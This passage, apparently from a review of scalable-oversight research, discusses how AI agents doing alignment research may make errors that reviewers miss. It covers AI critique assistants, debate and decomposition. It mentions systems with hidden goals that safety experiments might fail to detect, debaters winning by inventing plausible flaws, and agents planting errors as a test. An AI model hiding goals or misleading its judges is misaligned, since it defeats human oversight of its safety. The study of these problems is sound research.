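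People make these mistakes in their own research too, but Bowkis and colleagues think that AI systems' errors will be harder to find. Training on approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too strange for people to follow.

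Even correct papers can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose ten experiments each have a 20% chance of missing a system's hidden goals. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss them is about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that makes them all fail, the chance is at least 5%. Copies of one model may well share such assumptions without anyone noticing.

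Other sciences recover from such mistakes by testing ideas repeatedly. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. After a mistaken safety assessment, people might not get a second attempt, because they could deploy the dangerous system before discovering the error.

The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with human researchers, because nobody has compared how many undetected errors people and AI agents make in alignment research. Wen's experiment supports the point about training on approval, but only for short questions and programs. Some alignment research is also easier to check, because other researchers can rerun an experiment or see whether its prediction holds for a new model. AI systems could do much of this work under fairly good supervision, and some of it might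 produce better tools for judging the rest. The argument is strongest for the final step, where someone has to decide whether all the evidence shows that a system is safe.

### How much can help improve the judge?

One way to help a human judge is to provide an AI assistant. Saunders and colleagues tested this by asking people to write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Other people then looked for flaws, with or without suggestions from a model. They found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The suggestions didn't noticeably lead people to accept false criticisms, since 71% of criticisms were valid with help and 73% without.

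This is a large improvement, but people with an assistant still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The models also seemed better at detecting that a summary was flawed than at explaining what was wrong with it, and the gap didn't clearly shrink in stronger models. An assistant like this could have information that would help the judge but fail to explain it.

Later results depend on the task. Experts who audited an AI fact-checker's verdicts became much more accurate, while CriticGPT made no significant difference on hard programming problems. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could consult a chatbot did better on difficult questions than people or the chatbot alone.

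Another option is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. According to Recchia and colleagues, studies from 2023 and 2024 found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from one model that argued for a randomly assigned answer. With the same judge, accuracy also rose when the debaters were more capable, as supporters of debate would hope. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell with more capable models when the judge only read a solution.

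The baseline in this comparison is weak, though, because a single model told to defend a wrong answer is a very bad adviser. Engels and colleagues' estimate of 51.7% also suggests that a much weaker judge might gain almost nothing from a debate. Recchia and colleagues add that the benefit may disappear on harder problems, if the debaters increasingly rely on hunches they can't fully explain.

Most of these studies counted only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A judge who rejects a faulty program because of a bug that isn't there is scored as correct, but might reject a sound program for the same reason. *FindTheFlaws* therefore provides solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and other subjects, with experts' notes on what is wrong with each faulty one. Some of the coding examples include an argument that gives the right verdict on a program but misdescribes its errors.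 Researchers can use these to check whether a debater won by exposing a real flaw or by inventing a plausible one.

The third option is to split a judgement into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research. For example, someone still has to decide how much an experiment on a small model shows about a large one. The judge also has to combine the parts, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that properly handles evidence with shared assumptions, like the ten experiments above.

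They propose ways to measure how much each kind of help is worth. Non-experts could judge work on subjects where experts already know the answer. Researchers could also have AI agents hide errors in research papers, then count how many a team of people and AI assistants finds.
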